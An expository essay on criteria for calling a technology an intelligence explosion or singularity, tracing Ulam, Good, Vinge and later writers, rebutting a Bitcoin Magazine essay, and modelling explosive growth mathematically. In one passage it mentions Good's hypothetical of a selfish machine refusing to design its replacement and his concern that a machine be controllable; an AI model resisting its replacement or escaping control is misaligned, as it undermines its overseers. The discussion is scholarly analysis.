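# Criteria for Calling a Technology an Intelligence Explosion or a Singularity

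## What the two terms mean and which criteria have been proposed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each system helps build a more capable successor. A technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history, caused by technology, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Many writers treat the two as one event. People have applied the terms to the internet and to Bitcoin, which one essay calls a singularity. In 2026, several heads of AI companies applied them to the AI systems of the time.

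There are no agreed criteria for calling a technology an intelligence explosion or a singularity. Writers have proposed accelerating growth, self-improvement, superhuman intelligence, unpredictability, irreversibility and even indestructibility. They usually combine a few of these, and seldom say which are necessary and which only tend to accompany the others.

### The sources of the terms

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in people's lives. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark takes up one sentence, in a passage about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value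 abstract science less. Ulam paraphrased the conversation without dating it, saying who chose the word, or mentioning thinking machines. In complex analysis, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity. If the speakers meant the phrase technically, they had in mind a rule breaking down rather than a quantity growing to infinity.

The other term, "intelligence explosion", comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who developed it over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) outlined a route in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one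 with that of a baby, and then one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

The version that later writers quote is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine, by his definition, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The inference from there is short:

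1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine outdoes every human at designing machines, and could design machines better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

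Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 needs more support, because a designer better than any human may not be good enough to surpass itself. But humans, by assumption, designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer with the same resources should be able to design something better still. This supports only one round of improvement. Step 4, which Good left implicit, requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could improve forever without an explosion, because the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement.

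Good saw some of the gaps in his argument. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, as one did in a science fiction story he mentioned, but he answered that it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling. In 1962 he thought it "odds on" that there was none, and added that if there was, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. So for Good the explosion did not have to happen in a machine. His standard for the word was also lower than its later reputation suggests. In a note to the 1962 essay he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes the pace of research and does not require anything to become infinite.

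Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, combined the two ideas. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of "singularity" in print to a magazine column of January 1983, but a conference paper ten years later made the word popular. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might arrive: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain.

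Vinge quoted both of his predecessors and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it fast technology would bring only a glut of riches. Later in the same paper, however, he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence, and near the start he describes the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded". These are three separate criteria (a kind of mind, a process and a limit on foresight), and a technology could meet any one of them without the others.

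### How the meanings multiplied

By the time Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the literature, the word had picked up what he called an unfortunately large number of meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine, with some of their proponents:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it (the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart).
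- **Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of still better technology (Flake).
- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (Good, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky).
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** an intellect far beyond the best humans comes into being (the Singularity Institute, a research group that later changed its name).
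- **Prediction horizon:** the future becomes impossible to foresee (Vinge).
- **Phase transition:** life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as when artificial minds succeed humanity (Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen).
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection pays more and more but also destabilises the system, until a crisis changes its dynamics (Sornette, West).
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow down (Modis).
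- **Infinite progress:** some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time, which few if any people believe.

Some of these meanings overlap, and a few conflict. Those who see the singularity as an inflexion point expect progress to slow afterwards, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep accelerating. The last meaning has done a lot of harm relative to how many people hold it because, as Sandberg complained, it led people to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Even writers who share a meaning may disagree about whether the event is local (one machine or a small group takes off) or global, whether it takes hours or centuries, and whether to focus on a point in time or the process leading through it.

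Sandberg also gave a simple case that separates two criteria that usually appear together, superintelligence and accelerating machine intelligence. Human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. The machine passes the human level at time t = (X − a)/b and keeps improving at the same rate. People may still experience the crossing as sudden, because they notice differences in intelligence near their own level much better than differences far below it.

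A coarser but more popular classification comes from Yudkowsky (2007), who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and divided the field into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the *accelerating change* school is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. The *event horizon* school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The *intelligence explosion* school holds that minds improving minds create a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement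 of similar size, so the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon, which rules out prediction, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress departs from the earlier trend. A technology therefore cannot meet every criterion on a checklist, because a process smooth enough to date precisely cannot also be unpredictable.

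### Two attempts at a definition

Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, thought the disagreement was less fundamental than it seemed. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three characteristics: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The superintelligence is so far above the human range that IQ scores lose their meaning. The acceleration is in some quantity, such as computation per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. The discontinuity is a turning point after which the old way of understanding events fails. Eden noted that the accounts still split into two scenarios that journalists often confuse, one with a superintelligent machine and the other with a superintelligent enhanced human.

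Eden's criteria describe the literature around 2016 fairly well, but treating them all as necessary conflicts with some of his own sources. He treats von Neumann's remark as the canonical statement of discontinuity, yet it doesn't mention superintelligence, and Sandberg's straight-line case lacks acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses at length, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the arrival of smarter beings need be no more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

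Eden's discontinuity also combines two separate ideas, unpredictability and irreversibility. He explains it by the event horizon of a black hole. Outside observers cannot see past this boundary, which makes what lies beyond it unpredictable, and nothing that crosses it returns, which makes crossing it irreversible. Either property can occur without the other, since a change that surprises everyone can still be easy to undo, and people can knowingly make a permanent change.

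In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) define a singularity as a unique and disruptive event with "deep and irreversible implications", and they set three conditions for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, is necessary, while replication of that intelligence and its becoming visible to the world are "sufficient". They cannot mean this literally, since any popular piece of software is both copied and visible. A charitable reading is that the three conditions are jointly sufficient. Acceleration is not one of them. Lara and colleagues expect the last two conditions to follow once AGI exists, because von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself and because nobody could keep AGI secret.

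Their "formal metric" therefore measures only the first condition. They take nine abilities (learning, creativity, reasoning and so on) and seven achievements of AI, from the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 to game-playing systems of 2017. They assign subjective probabilities, starting from 50 per cent, and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The result, an 83 per cent chance that AGI will come, is the plain average of nine final scores, two of which never moved from 50 per cent. If a general intelligence needs all nine abilities, averaging is wrong. Multiplying these scores, as one would for independent requirements, gives about 14 per cent. Although the arithmetic is precise, the paper leaves the criterion itself about as vague as before.

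### The prediction horizon

Unpredictability is the criterion people most often associate with Vinge, though the idea predates him. Good ended his 1965 monograph, in a passage reproduced by organism.earth, by predicting that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Vinge based his argument for unpredictability on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through "what if" cases in their heads. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations even faster would be as different from us as we are from animals. He wrote that authors of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

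The strong version rests on the principle, stated in the Alignment Forum's entry on the singularity, that a predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it predicts. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's next move would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level.

A weak chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can confidently predict that it will win, because the player knows the machine's goal and how well it plays. The illustration therefore shows only that predicting moves takes equal skill, while predicting outcomes may take only a knowledge of goals and abilities. Physical law also constrains a superintelligence. If one were completely unpredictable, the precautions that the same writers recommend would be pointless. Good's proviso that the machine be docile makes sense only if people can say something beforehand about how it will behave. Vinge wrote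 that humans have the freedom to set the initial conditions, but that freedom is useful only if they can predict how the outcomes would differ.

Another difficulty is deciding whose predictions count. Sandberg writes that the future becomes impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience", which depends on who "our" refers to. A farmer in 1750 could not have foreseen the electricity grid, but an engineer in 1880 could have sketched one. A system's designers can often see further ahead than its users, and an enhanced human could presumably see further than either. The same technology may therefore be beyond the prediction horizon for one person and quite ordinary to another.

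Forecasters also fail to predict ordinary history, in which no superhuman minds are involved. If failure of prediction were enough, every big surprise of the past would have been a singularity. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting, were amazingly correct. But almost as soon as the war was over, he thought another calamity extremely likely, and it did not come. Good's date of 1978 also passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

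Some of these doubts were debated in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the concept. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen did so, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed for two weeks on a mailing list. By the end, Vinge's position was milder than the opaque wall. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced it to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This wording allows for degrees of understanding, which "unknowable" does not. He left open the form of the post-human world, in a line that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted back to him. He considered even very fast growth "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, as quoted in another message from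 the debate, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*.

This milder form of the horizon can be defended. In Yudkowsky's statement of the core claim, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Forecasters could therefore use their own minds as a rough model of the people who would make the future, and when a forecast failed, more facts or more time would often have helped. That model is wrong for a smarter mind. Forecasters cannot list the options such a mind would consider, and studying the facts further may not reveal them. Vinge's example is a dog's mind running at very high speed, which would probably not reach one human insight in a thousand years of thought. He used it to distinguish "weak" superhumanity, which is human-like thought sped up, from the "strong" kind, and this forecasting problem applies mainly to the strong kind. Strongly superhuman minds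 might also copy and merge parts of themselves, in which case the ordinary notion of a single agent with one set of interests would no longer apply.

I doubt that critics can fully answer this, but they may not need to. [The special difficulty comes from superhuman intelligence, so unpredictability is a symptom of that criterion and adds little as a test of its own.]

### Devices, processes and moments

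The criteria also differ in whether they describe a specific thing, a process involving many things, or a date in history.

| Criterion | Who proposed it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth | Von Neumann, as Ulam reported; Kurzweil; Eden | A process |
| Self-improvement | Good; Flake; Yudkowsky | A process |
| Superhuman intelligence | Good; Vinge; Eden; Lara and colleagues | A device, or another bearer such as a network or an enhanced human |
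| Unpredictability | Vinge; Eden, as part of discontinuity | A moment in history, relative to a forecaster |
| Irreversibility | Eden, as a "point of no return"; Lara and colleagues | A moment in history and its effects |
| Indestructibility | Advocates of the view that the internet and Bitcoin qualify | A device |

A technology can cause an intelligence explosion without being one, and confusing the two leads to bad arguments. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity or intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. No single system in that series is the explosion. An ultraintelligent machine that never designed a successor or upgraded itself would meet the criterion of superhuman intelligence but would not cause an explosion.

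Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, the technology of its chips, or the production of those chips. A software explosion requires only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion requires the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion requires all three, so chip factories could be an essential part of an intelligence explosion. The software loop has the shortest delays because only the training of new models holds it up, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

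Unlike the other criteria in the table, indestructibility is not among Sandberg's nine meanings, Eden's three characteristics, or the conditions that Lara and colleagues set. Good seems to have assumed that an ultraintelligent machine could be destroyed, since one of the ethical problems he foresaw in 1965 was whether people should dismantle such a machine once it became obsolete.

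## The argument that the internet and Bitcoin already qualify

Indestructibility appears as a mark of a singularity in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Is The Singularity*, an essay dated 3 October 2021. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central issuer, in which a worldwide network of computers keeps a common record of who owns what. The essay is advocacy from a publication devoted to the currency. It calls Bitcoin the "apex asset", warns that latecomers will be at "a huge comparative disadvantage", and links to companion pieces with titles such as "Bitcoin Has No Competition". Put in order, its argument runs as follows:

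1. A technological singularity is an intelligence explosion, and the internet is perhaps the broad intelligence explosion of our lifetime.
2. A singularity requires superintelligence. The internet reads, writes and transmits far more information than any human, so it is superintelligent.
3. A singularity is irreversible. If someone dismantled the internet, the knowledge of how to build it would remain and people would probably rebuild it. Distributed systems are practically indestructible.
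4. Bitcoin shares these traits in a narrower field, the storage and transfer of value. No single person can follow its computations, and it would be very hard to destroy.
5. So the internet and Bitcoin are "the technological singularity of distributed systems".

The conclusion does not follow, even if every premise is true. The essayist introduces superintelligence and irreversibility as necessary conditions for a singularity, then treats them as sufficient. The extinction of the dodo, for example, was irreversible but was not a singularity. This leaves an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on whether the internet and Bitcoin resemble an intelligence explosion in the respects that matter.

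The essay also weakens its own case near the end, where the essayist looks forward to a "seed" machine intelligence that would improve itself and pass human intelligence within a few iterations. That is Good's explosion, and it hasn't happened yet. The essayist expects Bitcoin to supply the machine's values, but this relies on two meanings of "value". Scarcity may give a currency a price, but it doesn't determine a machine's goals. A machine that only hoarded bitcoins would have a goal, but that goal would hardly amount to the "collective values" the essayist hopes to build into it.

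### Four senses of "singular"

The essayist starts with the dictionary meanings of "singular", one of a kind and remarkable, and concludes that Bitcoin is both. The essay then moves to the singularity inside a black hole, where density becomes infinite, and later to von Neumann's remark that human affairs could not continue as before. Because one word covers all four ideas, evidence that Bitcoin is one of a kind can look like evidence that human affairs could not continue as before.

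The Bitcoin network is unique, but so is the Eiffel Tower, and many other inventions are remarkable, including anaesthesia and the shipping container. As for infinity, the essayist concedes that Bitcoin's density is "something less than infinite" and instead calls it a financial black hole, arguing that it will absorb the market share of other stores of value. But a market share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so even total success would produce a curve that levels off. The essay's "event horizon" is a forecast that people who buy bitcoins will see no reason to sell them, although they remain free to do so.

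Only the historic break matches what most writers mean by a technological singularity. The philosopher Thorstad describes the hypothesized singularity as a discontinuity after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. The essay's evidence for a break is that financial products and services feel drastically different to their users than they did before Bitcoin, which falls far short of Thorstad's standard. The internet has changed much more of life than Bitcoin has, but so have printing and electricity, and neither made humanity's fate depend on how people interact with artificial agents.

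### Information handled and intelligence

Most of the argument rests on the claim that a system that handles more information than a human is more intelligent than a human, but a system can carry more information without being more intelligent. A courier on horseback who took a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes carried about 0.03 bits per second. A telegraph carried about 3, and a fibre-optic cable carries billions. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cyberneticist Heylighen estimates that the rate rose about 100 billion times over 200 years. If throughput were intelligence, the cable would be 100 billion times as intelligent as the courier, even though it cannot find a way round a flooded road and the courier could.

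Legg and Hutter (2007) give a better definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of those definitions, from 1921, equated intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. Legg and Hutter asked whether this would make a library or the internet intelligent, and answered that knowledge is not enough, because an intelligent system must also be able to use it for some purpose.

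They turned their definition into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million. No one can compute K exactly, but some systems are still easy to rank. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment, chess, and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

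The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. But if a system that does only one thing earns nothing outside one environment, its whole score comes from that environment, and it could rank high only under a weighting that ignored nearly all the others.

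The internet has a more basic problem, because the formula applies to an agent with a goal, and the internet has many users whose goals often conflict. The essayist nearly concedes this by writing that without Bitcoin machines have "no motivations, and no desires". On that view, the internet had no goals for decades before Bitcoin existed, and therefore had no intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition.

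A more serious proposal is that the agent is the internet together with its users, but superintelligence then needs a higher standard than the ability of one person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. This rules out narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Those experts would have the internet and an early version of Bitcoin, so a superintelligence would have to outperform people who already have both.

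High throughput may even reduce the need for some kinds of thinking. Genewein and colleagues discuss N. Lawrence's argument that humans form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines with fast connections may need such abstractions less. The argument is not decisive, since AI models trained on human data do seem to reason with human concepts to some extent. Genewein and colleagues also count fast input and output among the advantages of digital minds, but this speed helps a system that can already think and is not evidence that a system thinks.

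### What more computing power does for Bitcoin

The essayist argues that Bitcoin is intelligent in its own domain because its computations are too large for any person to follow, but these computations are mostly repetition. Bitcoin's record grows in blocks, which are batches of transactions, and computers called miners compete to add the next one. To win, a miner must find a version of the block whose hash, a number that a fixed formula produces from the block's contents, falls below a target. Miners search by trial and error, changing the block slightly and computing the hash again. Legg and Hutter point out that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence. Mining is also a much narrower task than chess, and they note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened, whereas the champion Garry Kasparov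 would still be a formidable player.

More computing power does not make the network add blocks faster in the long run either. Every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time those blocks took with an ideal of two weeks, as the developer guide *Block Chain* explains. It then multiplies the difficulty by two weeks divided by the time taken. Learn Bitcoin's *Difficulty Adjustment* adds that the difficulty cannot change by more than a factor of four in a single adjustment.

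Suppose that the network's computing power rises tenfold at the start of one of these periods and then stays constant:

| Period of 2,016 blocks | Computing power | Difficulty | Minutes per block | Length of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 days |
| First after the rise | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 days |
| Second | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 days |
| Third and later | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 days |

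After the first period, the difficulty would rise tenfold under the formula, but the limit caps the increase at fourfold. The second adjustment raises it by the remaining factor of 2.5. Over these two periods, which together last one week, miners add blocks four times as fast as usual on average, putting the record three weeks ahead of schedule. After that, ten times the computing power produces one block every ten minutes, the same rate as before.

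The real network behaves the same way. By February 2026 it was making about 10^21 attempts per second, according to the blog post *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026), and blocks were still about ten minutes apart, so each block took roughly 6 × 10^23 attempts. The ratio of computing power to difficulty stays almost constant, apart from noise and a dip in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining.

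An intelligence explosion needs positive feedback, but Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment is negative feedback. When miners add computing power, the network makes mining harder. Bitcoin Optech's *Difficulty adjustment algorithms* describes the aim as a steady ten-minute interval between blocks. The extra computing does make the record more expensive to falsify. The market may also have a positive loop, in which a higher price attracts miners, their work makes the currency more secure, and the added security attracts buyers. But that loop increases investment and security without improving the network's ability to solve new problems.

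In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. The growth of Bitcoin mining could at most be a speed explosion.

### Networks that wake up and the global brain

More careful writers have also thought that a network might become a superhuman mind. Vinge listed this as one route to the singularity. In 1993 he thought the internet was advancing faster than the other human-machine projects he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He reasoned that people in some sense add to their natural intelligence whenever they get better at finding information and passing it on. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" helped administrators run computer systems that might otherwise have failed because of their complexity.

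Vinge forecast that the internet might awaken, and more traffic alone would not fulfil that forecast. Hutter also lists the "awakening of the Internet" as one of several possible paths to a singularity.

Heylighen proposes a mechanism for this idea, starting from stigmergy, a form of indirect cooperation in which one agent changes a shared environment and the change prompts another agent to act. For example, an animal crossing a field flattens the grass, which makes the route easier for the next animal. Each animal that follows flattens it further, until a path forms. The animals don't have to plan the path or even know that the others exist.

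Heylighen describes two ways people on the web build on one another's actions. In the first, they rank things that already exist. When people link to a useful page, Google's PageRank algorithm counts the links and helps others find it, much as ants strengthen a scent trail that leads to food. In the second, they create something new, as strangers do when they improve one another's text on Wikipedia. Heylighen compares the first to the way frequently used connections between neurons grow stronger, and the second to conscious thought, in which a person writes down an idea, looks at it and revises it. He calls the system that could develop from both a "global brain".

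The shared medium can then speed up innovation. Once one person puts a solution into the medium, others can use and improve it. Some of their improvements make the medium itself better, so later solutions spread faster. Heylighen connects this loop with growth models that point to a singularity around 2040, though he says he does not want to put much emphasis on the date.

This argument is much better than the one from throughput because it depends on what people do with the information. But Heylighen thought the internet had grown too quickly to develop the institutions it needed, and that a discovery published online was more likely to be buried under less relevant material than to change the world. He thought Google and Wikipedia already gave their users a form of intelligence beyond any individual's, but he placed the global brain itself in the future.

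In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier intelligence explosion was social. Primates formed larger groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They believe the next explosion is "already here", in teams of humans and AI agents and within AI models themselves. In earlier work, they found that some reasoning models produce internal debates between different viewpoints, and that prompting more of this conversation made the models more accurate.

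The example of the scribe is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only individuals can be intelligent. But the historical examples use the word "explosion" very broadly. If Sumerian bookkeeping was part of an intelligence explosion, then surely the internet is too, and so is nearly every important institution. The term then no longer refers specifically to what Good meant, a rapid succession of ever better designers.

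### A civilisation that already improves itself

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, accepted something close to the essay's first premise four years before the essay appeared, but drew the opposite conclusion. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), he argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers, the internet and other people. He credited the design of AI to civilisation rather than to any individual, and noted that civilisation has long used its tools to make better tools. He thought this loop produced only roughly linear progress, because whenever one part of the system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and he expected the same limits to apply to better artificial brains.

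Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected mainly that Chollet used "self-improving" for any process with a positive feedback loop, however slow. A nuclear chain reaction also has a positive feedback loop, and the harmlessness of slower loops does not make it safe. Yudkowsky granted that recent science had progressed at a roughly steady pace, which he blamed largely on human bureaucracies. But he thought it plainly false that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, since the world economy does.

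The economic example refutes the general claim but doesn't show that an explosion is likely. An economy can grow exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, for a long time without the sudden surge that Yudkowsky expects from AI.

Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether intelligence can be general. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is full of patterns, which most possible problems lack. A rule that estimates a coin's bias from earlier tosses works for many coins. A human can also notice when tosses alternate and is therefore more general, even though neither can predict a fair coin. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, much as it does for Legg and Hutter.

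Part of the reply counts against the idea of the internet as a hive mind. Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine poorly, presumably because speech connects them so slowly. The game proves less about other kinds of work, such as writing an encyclopedia, where people can improve articles separately. A network may be brilliant at that and still be mediocre at chess, because a chess move can't be divided among people.

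The main question is how much of the loop still depends on slow human steps. In its reply, MIRI guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress by a factor of 50, which would be a dramatic acceleration despite large bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. Much research, unlike Go, lacks fixed rules and a clear winner, though this objection has weakened somewhat since 2017. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements a proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, becomes infinite in finite time.

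### Who improves the internet and Bitcoin

Engineers use the internet to improve the internet, by sharing code, ordering parts and looking up one another's solutions. This feedback loop fits what Sandberg calls self-improving technology. An intelligence explosion also requires the system itself to become a better designer. For most of the internet's history, the designers were people with roughly the same brains as their grandparents. The essayist likewise notes that humans have about the same biological potential for intelligence as the ancient Egyptians.

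The internet has plausibly accelerated technology, although measuring by how much would require historical data. As Evans and colleagues note, developers train large language models on the accumulated record of human communication, and the internet made much of that record easy to collect. If those models go on to design better successors, the internet will also have helped cause an intelligence explosion.

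The analogy is weaker for Bitcoin. The essay's example of the network solving problems "outside of its original scope" is the Lightning Network, a system for faster payments that human programmers designed. Bitcoin may prove very hard to destroy, and people may rebuild it if someone succeeds, but a self-improving system has to change its own workings repeatedly. Bitcoin's holders value rules that nobody can easily change, and much of its appeal to the essayist is that no government can capture it. According to Learn Bitcoin, the difficulty rule has stayed the same in substance since 2009, and its only edit, in July 2010, dealt with a case that has never occurred.

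## Mathematical models of explosive and singular growth

Positive feedback alone does not make an explosion. How dramatic a feedback loop becomes depends on how strongly the size of a quantity affects the speed of its growth. Economists and AI forecasters often describe this with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is some measure of ability, such as the speed of computers or the skill of an AI system. The left side is the rate at which A grows, k is a positive constant, and r is the returns exponent. Doubling A multiplies its rate of growth by 2^r.

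### The growth equation

When r is below 0, each gain in A makes the next one slower. When r is 0, A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. When r is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1, the percentage rate stays constant, so A grows exponentially, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate.

Above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. A few lines of algebra give the date, starting from a value A₀ at time 0:

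1. Rearranging the equation gives A^(−r) dA = k dt.
2. Integrating both sides from time 0 to time t gives [A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)] / (r − 1) = kt.
3. Because r is above 1, the exponent 1 − r is negative, so A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A grows without limit.
4. The left side therefore approaches A₀^(1−r) / (r − 1), and A becomes infinite at t* = A₀^(1−r) / [k(r − 1)].

The formula is simpler in terms of the initial percentage growth rate, g = kA₀^(r−1). It becomes t* = 1 / [g(r − 1)]. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the equation gives these values:

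| r | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 50 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 12.3 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 2.84 | 1,024 | Year 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | – | Year 10 |

With r = 2, doubling A also doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the whole infinite series takes ten, at which point A becomes infinite. With r = 1.1, the curve looks almost exponential for the first decade, but it also becomes infinite at a finite date.

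The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he tried exponents closer to 1. With the exponent written as (n + 1)/n, and k and A₀ set to 1, the singularity falls at time n. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.01 therefore delays the singularity from time 1 to time 100 but does not prevent it.

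*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines a singularity mainly by this kind of growth to infinity. It uses the formula for t* as an upper limit on when capability becomes infinite, provided that capability always grows at least as fast as the equation with r above 1.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI research could have an exponent above 1. He starts from economist Charles Jones's model, in which the level of technology, A, increases at the rate δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and β is above 0 because people tend to make the easier discoveries first. With a fixed number of researchers, A has an exponent below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

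But if AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. L is then proportional to A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question about research. Ord also points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, since the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

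### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

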